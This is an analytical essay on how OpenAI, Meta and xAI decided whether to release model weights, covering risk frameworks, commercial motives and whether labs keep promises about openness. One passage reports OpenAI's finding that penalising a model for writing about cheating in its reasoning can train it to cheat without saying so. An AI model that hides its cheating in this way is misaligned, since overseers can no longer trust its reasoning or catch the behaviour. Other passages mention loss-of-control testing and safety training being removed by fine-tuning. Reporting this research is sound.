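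Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, replicated GPT-2 and published the weights before OpenAI ended its restriction. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted the code of a similar model, rebuilt the training text by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They defended the release by arguing that many others could replicate GPT-2 too, and that such models were the best tool for countering machine-written text.

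Connor Leahy, who also replicated GPT-2, decided not to release his version. In *Addendum*, he reasons that even a weak copy could save someone much of the computing needed to make a stronger one. Hugging Face and two American research groups also withheld their largest models. OpenAI concluded in August that coordination was "difficult, but possible", though it took only one group to release a full-sized model to the public. OpenAI had published the method, so withholding the weights worked only while few people were willing to pay for the training.

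The restriction kept a model like GPT-2 from the public for six to nine months. OpenAI still judged the approach worthwhile. Its final report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), discusses staged release and research partnerships as ways to study the risks of models as they get larger. Researchers disagreed about the delay from the start. MIT Technology Review reported that some called it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

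In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear about GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from how people use them. The caution may still have been reasonable in 2019, when nobody knew how people would use such a model. GPT-2's harmlessness also doesn't show that staged release would work for a dangerous model. Staged release helps only if harm from a weaker version shows up before the stronger version is out, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not detect every misuse.

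### From selling access to withholding the method

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights. In May 2020 the company published a paper describing its design and training, and two weeks later it began selling access through its own service without releasing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, small businesses could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off people who misused the model. That September it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

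Some evidence supports the argument about misuse. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI could not have done this if the hackers had been running downloaded copies of the models.

Even before GPT-3, OpenAI had dropped a broader commitment from its American tax filings. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, shows that the filings for 2016 and 2017 included the words "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", and that the filing for 2018, the year of the charter, left them out. The charter had forecast that OpenAI would publish less research, not that it would be less open about its plans. Bostrom and Krakovna both thought openness about plans was usually good at any stage. The omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI's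 behaviour changed.

The sharpest change in practice came with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's report on the model included its scores on many exams and safety testers' findings, but omitted its size and design, the hardware and computing power behind it, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI joked that people could "call it shut on 'Open' AI" because the 98-page report disclosed nothing about the training data.

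Sutskever told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, that OpenAI was being secretive mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. He repeated this in a talk that April, according to Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). When the interviewer asked whether safety or money had driven the decision, he answered that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the driver. He said OpenAI was in "the competitive phase", but that safety would one day be the obvious reason to withhold a model. His example was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, from renting the space to hiring the technicians.

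In an interview with The Verge, quoted in Fortune (2023), Ilya Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", because AGI would one day be so powerful. In his 2016 email to Musk, however, he had treated early openness as part of the plan.

OpenAI published less, as its charter had forecast. The charter gave "safety and security concerns" as the cause, but OpenAI's chief scientist said the main cause in 2023 was competition, which the charter had not mentioned as a reason to publish less.

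### A partial return to open weights

OpenAI kept its main language models closed during these years but still released some weights, including those of Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches pictures with text. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". In the full answer, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority.

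The timing suggests a commercial motive. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had admitted DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. Naveen Rao of Databricks told the magazine that value was moving from models to the products that companies build with them. An open-weight model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or send their data to OpenAI.

In July 2025 Altman postponed the planned model to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August, after its staff had tried and failed to make the larger one highly dangerous. It described the models' design but did not publish the training data. On 7 August it launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed. In October it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort text by rules the user writes, to help other companies moderate content.

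In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which did better on most reasoning tests than GPT-4 had in 2023, when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's technical details. Its record therefore does not fit a single switch from open to closed. OpenAI seems to release weights when a model is some distance behind its best one and adds little to what people can already download. That policy may be sensible, but it means that the timing of a release depends on what competitors have released as well as on the model's own abilities.

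### What the 2026 principles keep and drop

In April 2026 Altman published five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He keeps the charter's opposition to concentrated power and the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

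The principles do not mention publishing research. They omit the charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less and its statement that sharing safety research would become more important. In the charter, OpenAI also committed to "driving the broad adoption" of safety research across the field. Altman writes only that OpenAI must make safe systems and "continue to do great work on technical alignment", which it could do without sharing its methods. He also leaves out the charter's promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first.

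The closest thing to the old forecast is a remark that OpenAI may sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning that it might give users less freedom in order to protect society. That could include restricting a model, but the remark doesn't say what would happen to papers or weights. Euronews (2026) also notes that the newer text says society must contend with each new level of AI ability, while the charter emphasized OpenAI building AGI safely more.

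It isn't clear whether the charter still applies. OpenAI still had it on its website in June 2026, two months after the principles appeared, but Altman doesn't mention it in them. He does promise to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and he could easily begin by explaining why the principles leave out the charter's passage on publishing.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman contrasts a few companies controlling superintelligence with people everywhere having access to it, but leaves out the possibility of a market with many competing providers. He mostly uses "democratization" to mean that many people can use OpenAI's services and that democratic processes shape the key decisions. Neither requires OpenAI to share anything that would help someone build a rival system.

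### Public results from a private model

OpenAI has since published work that reveals much about what a system can do but little about how it works. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions from an unreleased version of its Astra model. Each solution came with a version of the argument that a computer could check, and OpenAI disclosed that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices.

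On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which reported solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising the company called the work "the beginning, not the completion".

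Mathematics suits this kind of openness unusually well, because a reader can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. Keeping the model private therefore does not make the result less trustworthy. But researchers also want to know how the model found its proofs and what it can't do. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. So the model made progress on roughly 9% of them, a more informative figure than the number of papers. Without access to the model, outsiders cannot repeat the attempt or study the failures.

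The release also revealed an ability to the public before the model was on sale. This partly meets Kokotajlo's demand that companies publish the results of their best internal systems, but a collection of proofs doesn't give outsiders the access or the safety case he also wanted. Publishing the proofs also showed competitors what was possible and gave customers an impressive advertisement.

### Whether OpenAI shares more safety research

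OpenAI almost certainly publishes more about safety than it did in 2018, when it had no widely used products to report on. It now publishes a "system card" describing the risks and test results for most major models. Some of its studies have been useful to other laboratories. In December 2023 it published experiments, with code, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In March 2025 it warned that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning can train it to cheat without mentioning it. The gpt-oss risk study gave other developers a way to test open weights before release.

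It is harder to say whether safety makes up a larger share of what OpenAI publishes, because nobody seems to have made a careful count and the result would depend on what was included. OpenAI's list of research posts from 2026 mixes studies with product news, such as a new memory system for ChatGPT. System cards also differ from the research the charter described. A system card describes how one product performed, often without enough detail to repeat the tests, and it can be long without containing anything another lab could use.

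Some former staff found the company too restrictive even about policy research. Miles Brundage, who had helped run the GPT-2 release, left in October 2024 and wrote that he wanted more freedom to publish. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but said the constraints had become too much for him. One departure can't show how much research OpenAI held back, but it does suggest that restricting one kind of publishing can make other kinds harder, because a company under close scrutiny has reasons to review everything its staff write.

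OpenAI has published more safety research, as its charter predicted, but the prediction has probably not come true as fully as the charter's readers would have hoped. OpenAI also cut its publishing of methods much further than the charter required, since the charter said only that it would publish less. The growth in safety documents does not make up for that loss to science, though it may be a good exchange for anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument against sharing methods late.

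### Telling safety from commercial interest

When safety and profit both favour closing, a company's decision to close is almost no evidence of which one mattered. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care mostly about safety or mostly about profit, and that either kind would withhold a valuable new model 90% of the time. After the company withholds one, the observer should still think the two equally likely. A decision that sacrifices profit is more informative. If a safety-minded company would postpone a profitable launch 60% of the time and a profit-minded one only 20% of the time, an observer who sees a postponement should raise the probability that the company is safety-minded from 50% to 75%.

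By that standard, the GPT-2 decision is better evidence of concern about safety than the GPT-3 or GPT-4 decisions. OpenAI was not selling language models in February 2019, so it had little revenue to protect, although it gained publicity. With GPT-3 it had a product to sell, and it listed money first among its reasons. With GPT-4, Sutskever's admission is credible because it made the company look worse. Many people would have believed him if he had given safety as the main reason.

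What a company withholds can also indicate its motive. Kahn reports that OpenAI would not disclose GPT-4's carbon footprint. Nobody could use that number to make a weapon, but a competitor might use it to estimate how much computing power the training took. A company concerned only with misuse would also have less reason to withhold a model once people could download a stronger one. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 fit that reasoning, but it still had not released GPT-3's weights by August 2025, when it made the far more capable gpt-oss free to download.

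These tests can't settle the matter because, by Bostrom's argument about races, a commercial advantage can also be a safety measure, and anything that protects a careful lab's lead may make the world safer, including secrecy about its carbon footprint. A lab that sincerely believes it is the careful one can use this argument to justify almost any trade secret.

OpenAI's critics doubt that it can rely on that argument. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the company's mission. He wrote that this change and the company's restructuring as a for-profit business signalled that it now put profits before the safety of its products. OpenAI answered that it had changed its wording and approach to serve the same goal, and Gioino notes that it still discusses safety when it describes its mission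 online. Neither version of the mission required OpenAI to withhold or release anything.

OpenAI's motive may not matter much for judging a past decision, since keeping GPT-4's training method secret had the same effect on competitors whatever the reason. The motive matters more for predicting what OpenAI will do when safety and profit conflict. Pressure from DeepSeek in early 2025 gave OpenAI a commercial reason to release weights, and it delayed gpt-oss for less than four weeks to run more tests. The tests came out well, so it is unknown whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

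## What has Meta promised about open weights, and what has it done?

While OpenAI kept its main models closed, Meta gave its best ones away and argued that this was good for the world. It has since begun to sell its strongest models as closed services and to release the weights of weaker ones. Zuckerberg has at various times linked these decisions to safety, business and competition from China.

### From Llama to a more cautious policy

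In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them, but someone posted them online within about a week. That July it let the public download Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially. In June, though, it had withheld Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, because of the risk of misuse.

In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta made. He said Meta would keep a model closed if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and releasing it seemed irresponsible. He did not say which abilities would count.

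Three months later Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its best model at the time. In a letter published the same day, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" and did not repeat the exception. His business reasons were that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed model, and that giving Llama away cost Meta little because it did not sell access to models.

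Meta then lost its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek, a loss that *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) describes as the company's "real wake-up call". Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, but did not release it. Zuckerberg then took personal charge of rebuilding Meta's AI work and hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer.

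In a letter published in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta might not release its most advanced models. On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg said Meta's thinking had not really changed, since it had never released everything. But he added that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, so sharing them might mainly help competitors. Meta did not yet have a new model when he gave these safety and commercial reasons for keeping models closed.

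### What Meta opened and closed in 2026

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), but did not say which ones. Meta released several more models that year.

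| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | No release announced |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | No release announced |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Promised on 10 August, released on 15 October |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Released at launch |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Meta wants to keep the model proprietary |

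Zuckerberg made the August promise in his essay on the balance of power, writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 only five days earlier with no provision for releasing its weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would follow within a few weeks. Meta kept the promise, but took a little over nine weeks.

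Meta made no such promise about its next models. Constantin reported that when Muse Spark 1.3 came out, Meta would not say whether it would open the weights. Meta then launched Muse Wonder, which it said could compete with the best models in the world (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Customers can use it through Meta's paid service for developers and its coding tool, but Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) offers no weights. As of early December, Meta does not appear to have released or promised them.

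Three days after launching Muse Wonder, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that uses 42 billion of them for each token. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Other companies have since prepared copies for people to run on their own machines, including Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

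Meta released its small Muse Glimmer models under Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI had used for gpt-oss, but wrote its own Muse Model License for the much stronger Muse Spark Open. That licence includes what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", though many developers can still use the model for free.

### What Meta's risk thresholds require

In February 2025, while still working on Llama 4, Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework, a policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release. It revised the policy when it launched Muse Spark. The April 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, and includes a log of changes.

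| Risk level | When a model reaches it under the 2026 version | 2025 instruction | 2026 instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk for that kind of release | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
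| Moderate or lower | It has relevant abilities but could not contribute substantially | Release | Deploy |

The new instructions weaken the old ones less than they appear to. The 2025 version already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model after reducing the risk to moderate, and the 2026 version still requires that reduction. Meta also made the main test stricter. It previously checked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the model would be the essential factor. It now mostly checks whether the model would be a material factor, which should be true of more models.

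The instruction for critical models is harder to interpret. A model can be critical because Meta can't make the planned release safe, yet Meta may release it once it has reduced the risk to moderate. The most likely way to do that is to change the release plan, for instance by offering the model as a closed service instead of releasing the weights.

Meta can also decide that a catastrophe is possible before anyone attempts one. In the hacking tests, a model first tries simple puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta treats it as high-risk and delays the release to run harder tests. The model would still count as high-risk after those tests if, for example, it broke into a realistic company network without setting off any alarms.

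### Whether open weights face a stricter test

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) states that the same standards apply to open models, models offered through a service, and closed models, but the tests differ. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who send requests through its service and try to get around the safeguards. For open weights, it also considers attackers who train the model further. Before releasing open weights, Meta's staff would train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do.

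The same model can therefore be a moderate risk when offered as a service and a high risk when released for download. Meta expects this difference for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It considers loss of control about as likely with either kind of release, and possible even when only its own staff use the model.

Meta measures a model's danger against what people could do without general-purpose AI. This avoids the rising baseline that Wallace and colleagues warned about, because by this standard a dangerous Chinese model doesn't make an equally dangerous Meta model acceptable. Meta also tests comparable models from other companies, but only to put its own results in context.

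The framework gives less detail about how to make a high-risk model safe enough for open release. As an example of an acceptable result in biology, Meta suggests a model that responds safely to at least 80% of test requests, and to 40% when testers use common methods of attack. That standard may be useful for a service Meta can monitor, but it is poor protection for open weights because Meta gives no figure for how much further training the safeguards must withstand.

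This gap matters for Muse Spark Open because Meta's main extra precaution was more safety training, which people can usually undo quickly. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for training the model further, which could make the safety training easier to undo. Removing the safeguards may do little harm if the model's underlying abilities pose only a moderate risk, but it could do a lot of harm if Meta relied on refusals to reduce the risk.

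Meta reported in October that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds for release under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The name is new, so the thresholds may differ from April's. Meta refers readers to a page called "Developing capable models responsibly" for the policy and the special considerations around open weights. It published detailed results in a document accompanying the model and said the full evaluation report would follow "soon". In April, Meta had said it would update its safety report promptly when a closed model became an open one. A short delay may be consistent with that wording, but if anyone found a serious mistake in the full report, people would already have downloaded the weights.

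### Who makes the decision

Under the April framework, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk decide which risk level a model has reached. After Meta has added safeguards, staff from several departments can review the remaining risk. Either executive can then approve the model or ask for more tests or safeguards, but the chief AI officer supervises the director and has overall responsibility.

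In August, Zuckerberg announced a further check. He wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how to release superintelligence, and that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each release met them. How much this binds Meta depends on how independent the board is from Zuckerberg, who controls the company.

The framework applies only to "Frontier AI", which includes models trained with at least 10^26 operations and models likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing ones. Muse Glimmer is probably too small to qualify.

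Under the framework, Meta may release the weights of a model rated moderate, but it doesn't have to, and it can still withhold them for commercial reasons. The framework could therefore explain why Meta withheld a particular model, but not why it released another.

### Whether danger explains the closed models

The limit Zuckerberg described in 2024 applies to models that are too dangerous to release as weights. Meta does not appear to have published a finding that any Muse model is that dangerous. In its April post, Meta reported that Muse Spark had strong safeguards in every area it measured and lacked the autonomy to escape human control. Meta gave no safety reason in the post for keeping the weights private.

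These results don't prove that the weights would have been safe to release, because Meta can't monitor downloaded copies or stop people fine-tuning them.

Safety testing could also explain the delay in releasing Muse Spark 1.2's weights. Meta may have launched the model as a service, tested an altered version over the next two months, and released the weights when the results were good. But it promised the weights on 10 August and reported only in October that the model had met its thresholds. Either Meta already had good results in August or it made the promise before knowing whether the model would pass.

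Meta has partly explained why it wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang cited security and performance. "Security" could mean preventing cyberattacks, but neither reason shows that the model crossed a threshold.

Muse Wonder is also some way behind the best models. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 44 on its general index of AI ability, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably ahead of Muse Wonder on this index, since it was only slightly behind the best closed models, so releasing Muse Wonder might add little to what people can already download. Meta could still have a good safety reason for withholding it. A model with a modest general score may be unusually capable in biology or hacking, and under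 Meta's framework a danger still counts even if someone else has already created it.

### Whether Meta opens the model below its best

A commercial policy explains the timing better. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after it had started offering Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so customers who wanted Meta's best model still had to use its own service. In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" because competitors copy new ideas within months. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 private for about that long, 71 days. This may be a coincidence, but it shows that a fairly short delay can protect much of a model's commercial value.

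In 2024, Zuckerberg could say that giving Llama away did not reduce Meta's sales, but the company now charges developers to use its models and offers Muse Wonder Full, its strongest version, to subscribers of its coding tool. *Life After Llama* interpreted the closed launch of Muse Spark as a move to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. The commercial terms on Muse Spark Open also fit this explanation, since they can protect Meta's income from other companies.

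Other companies do something similar. Google releases small open-weight models called Gemma while keeping its main Gemini models closed. In August 2025 Musk's company xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, when it was already selling Grok 4. A company that opens an older or weaker model can attract developers and benefit from the tools they build without losing many customers for its best model.

The delay can also make releases safer, even when the motive is commercial. But if Meta always released the weights of the model just below its best, it would release a more capable model each year and eventually a dangerous one, unless its risk thresholds prevented it.

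### Whether Chinese competition changed the policy

Meta presented its return to open weights partly as a response to China. According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg described Meta's open models as critical to challenging those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. In the essay, he argues that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI because much of the AI people use worldwide will be open source. He wants American open models to improve and opposes banning Chinese ones, because he thinks a ban would leave people with worse AI.

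By then many of Llama's users had moved to Qwen and other Chinese models, so Meta had a reason to win them back. Zuckerberg also asked the US government for fewer restrictions on training data and for protection of distillation, arguing that American open models could not lead otherwise. A promise to release such models makes that request more persuasive.

But after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, Meta became more cautious about releasing its models and then launched Muse Spark closed. A company facing a better open model may release more to keep its users, or it may keep its next model closed to earn back the cost of catching up. Meta seems to have first kept its model closed to recover that cost, and later released somewhat more to keep its users.

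Zuckerberg also made an argument about China in 2024, when he wrote that closing American models would not keep them out of Chinese hands, because spies could steal them, and would mainly deprive smaller companies and universities. He now worries more that Chinese models will become the ones everyone uses. This change makes competition a plausible reason why Meta returned to open weights in August, but it doesn't explain why Meta chose Muse Spark 1.2 over a stronger model.

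### What evidence would separate the explanations

These explanations are compatible. Meta could withhold models above a danger threshold, choose which of the others to release for commercial reasons, and release more when Chinese competitors do well. The evidence so far supports the commercial explanation most strongly. Competition probably influenced the decision to release open weights again, and there is little public evidence that the danger threshold has yet kept any Muse model closed.

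Meta could check the last point by publishing how Muse Wonder performed in safety tests after its staff deliberately fine-tuned it for harmful purposes. If the altered model reached the high level, Meta would have a good safety reason for withholding the weights, but a result well below that level would make commercial interest the more likely reason. If Meta never ran this test, it decided to withhold the weights without that evidence.

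Later releases could show more clearly whether the threshold matters. Suppose Muse Wonder turns out to be too dangerous to release as open weights, and Meta then launches a much better model. Meta would have less commercial reason to keep Muse Wonder closed, so continuing to withhold it would be good evidence that the threshold matters, while releasing it without much stronger safeguards would be good evidence that it doesn't. Releasing Muse Spark 1.3 would be much weaker evidence, because that model is probably both safer than Muse Wonder and less valuable to Meta.

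China's influence on Meta's releases would be easier to see if Chinese companies released fewer open models. DeepSeek's December policy allows it to withhold a model that comes too close to its red lines, and other Chinese developers might also keep their best models closed. If Meta then stopped opening its own models without having changed its tests or paid services, Chinese competition was probably the main reason it had been releasing them. But Meta might keep releasing weights anyway to compete with Amazon, whose Ergo has already overtaken Muse Spark Open as the leading American open-weight model.

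## Can a promise to restrict openness later be believed?

Meta kept its August promise to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but it had stronger models to sell by then, so it gave up fairly little by doing so. A promise to stop releasing weights once models become dangerous is harder to trust, because the developer has to keep it just when its models are most valuable. Bostrom noticed this difficulty in 2016, and economists had studied it in government policy for decades before that.

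### Why a sincere plan can fail

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for its maker when it is announced but no longer best when it must be carried out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But if people build anyway, protecting their houses becomes better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build. The government may have meant what it said, and it makes a sensible choice at each stage, but it ends up with the houses it didn't want and a bill for protecting them.

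The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a firm rule against building on the flood plain avoids this problem, since nobody will need flood relief later if there are no houses there. Patents raise the same problem. A government promises them to encourage inventors, but once an invention exists, the public would gain most if everyone could copy it.

Policymakers who are free to choose at every moment can do worse than those with less freedom, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*. This happens because other people act on what they expect the policymakers to do. Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics for work that began with this idea.

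### A promise to close, in numbers

Suppose a lab promises to stop releasing weights when its models reach a certain threshold. The promise earns it trust worth 5, perhaps because officials regulate it less and cautious researchers want to work there. When its models reach the threshold, the lab would lose 8 in users and influence by closing. It would lose only 3 by staying open, but society would lose 50.

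| What the lab does | Trust gained at first | Cost at the threshold | Total for the lab | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to close, and closes | 5 | 8 | −3 | 0 |
| Promises to close, but stays open | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| Makes no promise and stays open | 0 | 3 | −3 | 50 |

By the time the threshold is reached, the lab has already benefited from being trusted. It would now lose 8 by closing and 3 by staying open, so it will stay open unless the penalty for breaking its promise is more than 5. A lab that gave society's loss more than a tenth of the weight it gave its own would close even if there were no penalty. But it would have to believe that society's loss was really 50, and a lab that wants to stay open has a motive to believe the danger is smaller.

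If people foresee that the lab will stay open, they won't trust it, and it ends up at −3. It would also end up at −3 if it bound itself to its promise, since it would gain 5 from trust and later lose 8. So the lab would have a selfish reason to make its promise binding only if trust were worth more than 5. Society has a much stronger reason to want a binding promise, because it would avoid a loss of 50, while the lab would lose an extra 5. Outsiders may therefore have to supply the penalty for breaking the promise.

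The penalty must also be larger if a breach might go unnoticed. If outsiders have a one in four chance of recognising that the lab passed the threshold, the penalty must be more than 20. Companies often keep promises because they want people to trust the next one, but this motive is weaker for a lab that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead of everyone else.

### Promises to stay open, and to open later

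A developer that promises to stay open until its models become dangerous may want to close earlier for profit as the models become more valuable, and cite safety as the reason. Some developers also promise to open a model's weights once newer models have replaced it, and they may be tempted to keep putting this off.

A penalty that helps with one of these promises can make another less reliable. For example, a heavy fine for releasing a dangerous model gives a profit-minded lab a good excuse to close long before the danger point. Some promises are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether weights are online, and so whether a developer met a promised release date, but people may disagree about whether a model is dangerous enough to justify closing. A missed release date is also the easiest failure to fix, since the developer can release the model the next day.

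Even so, xAI has struggled to keep such a promise. It opened its first model, Grok 1, in March 2024, about four months after launching it, according to Futurism. Futurism called Musk's position hypocritical because he kept later models closed while accusing OpenAI of abandoning openness. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 and said it would do the same with Grok 3 within six months, as Jiang reported in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Asked in February 2026, when the six months were up, whether Grok 3 would be open, Musk answered "Yes" (TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026)). But *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, described the model as still unreleased about a year after the promise.

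Safety probably doesn't explain this delay, because people can already download much stronger models. xAI may have had little to lose by continuing to wait. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* reports that the company also missed a deadline unrelated to weights, when it published a draft safety framework but didn't finish it by the date it had set. xAI did publish a final version later.

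xAI can open things quickly when it needs people's trust. In July 2026, users discovered that its coding tool, Grok Build, could upload whole folders of their private files to the company's storage. xAI published the tool's code within about a day, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*.

A developer can also keep a promise to open a model but open it less fully than people expected. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* notes that xAI's licence limited what companies could build from Grok 2.5 and sell.

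### What the Musk lawsuit decided

Musk's case against OpenAI might have shown whether a court would enforce a promise to stay open. His complaint accused OpenAI of breaking commitments to open-source its language models and remain a non-profit, while OpenAI denied that any formal founding agreement existed (SiliconANGLE (2026)). In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the case to go to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she called the evidence unclear but noted Musk's claim that he had made both commitments conditions of his donations.

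At the trial, Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. A lawyer for OpenAI's side answered that Musk had given his $38 million without conditions (Michigan Public (2026)).

The jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI took less than two hours to find that he had missed the three-year limit for bringing his claims, and it did not rule on their merits (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, SiliconANGLE reports.

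The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had promised to be open or had broken such a promise. Musk might have struggled to prove either even if he had sued in time, because the founders' public promise of openness conflicted with their private emails, including his own. A promise made in interviews and emails is much harder to enforce than a signed contract that lists what a company must release and when.

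### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such adjustment publicly. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model after reducing the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

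The exception is reasonable in principle, since strict limits prevent little harm when people can get an equally dangerous system elsewhere. But the condition may be easy to meet, and GLM-5.3, with its weak safeguards, might already meet it. As with DeepSeek's levels, one careless release could loosen the rules for every developer with such an exception. Gary Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, argued in a LinkedIn message that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions.

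OpenAI does not appear to have used the exception so far, and it has sometimes done more than its rules required. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the 2025 version of the rules no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, but OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss before releasing it that August.

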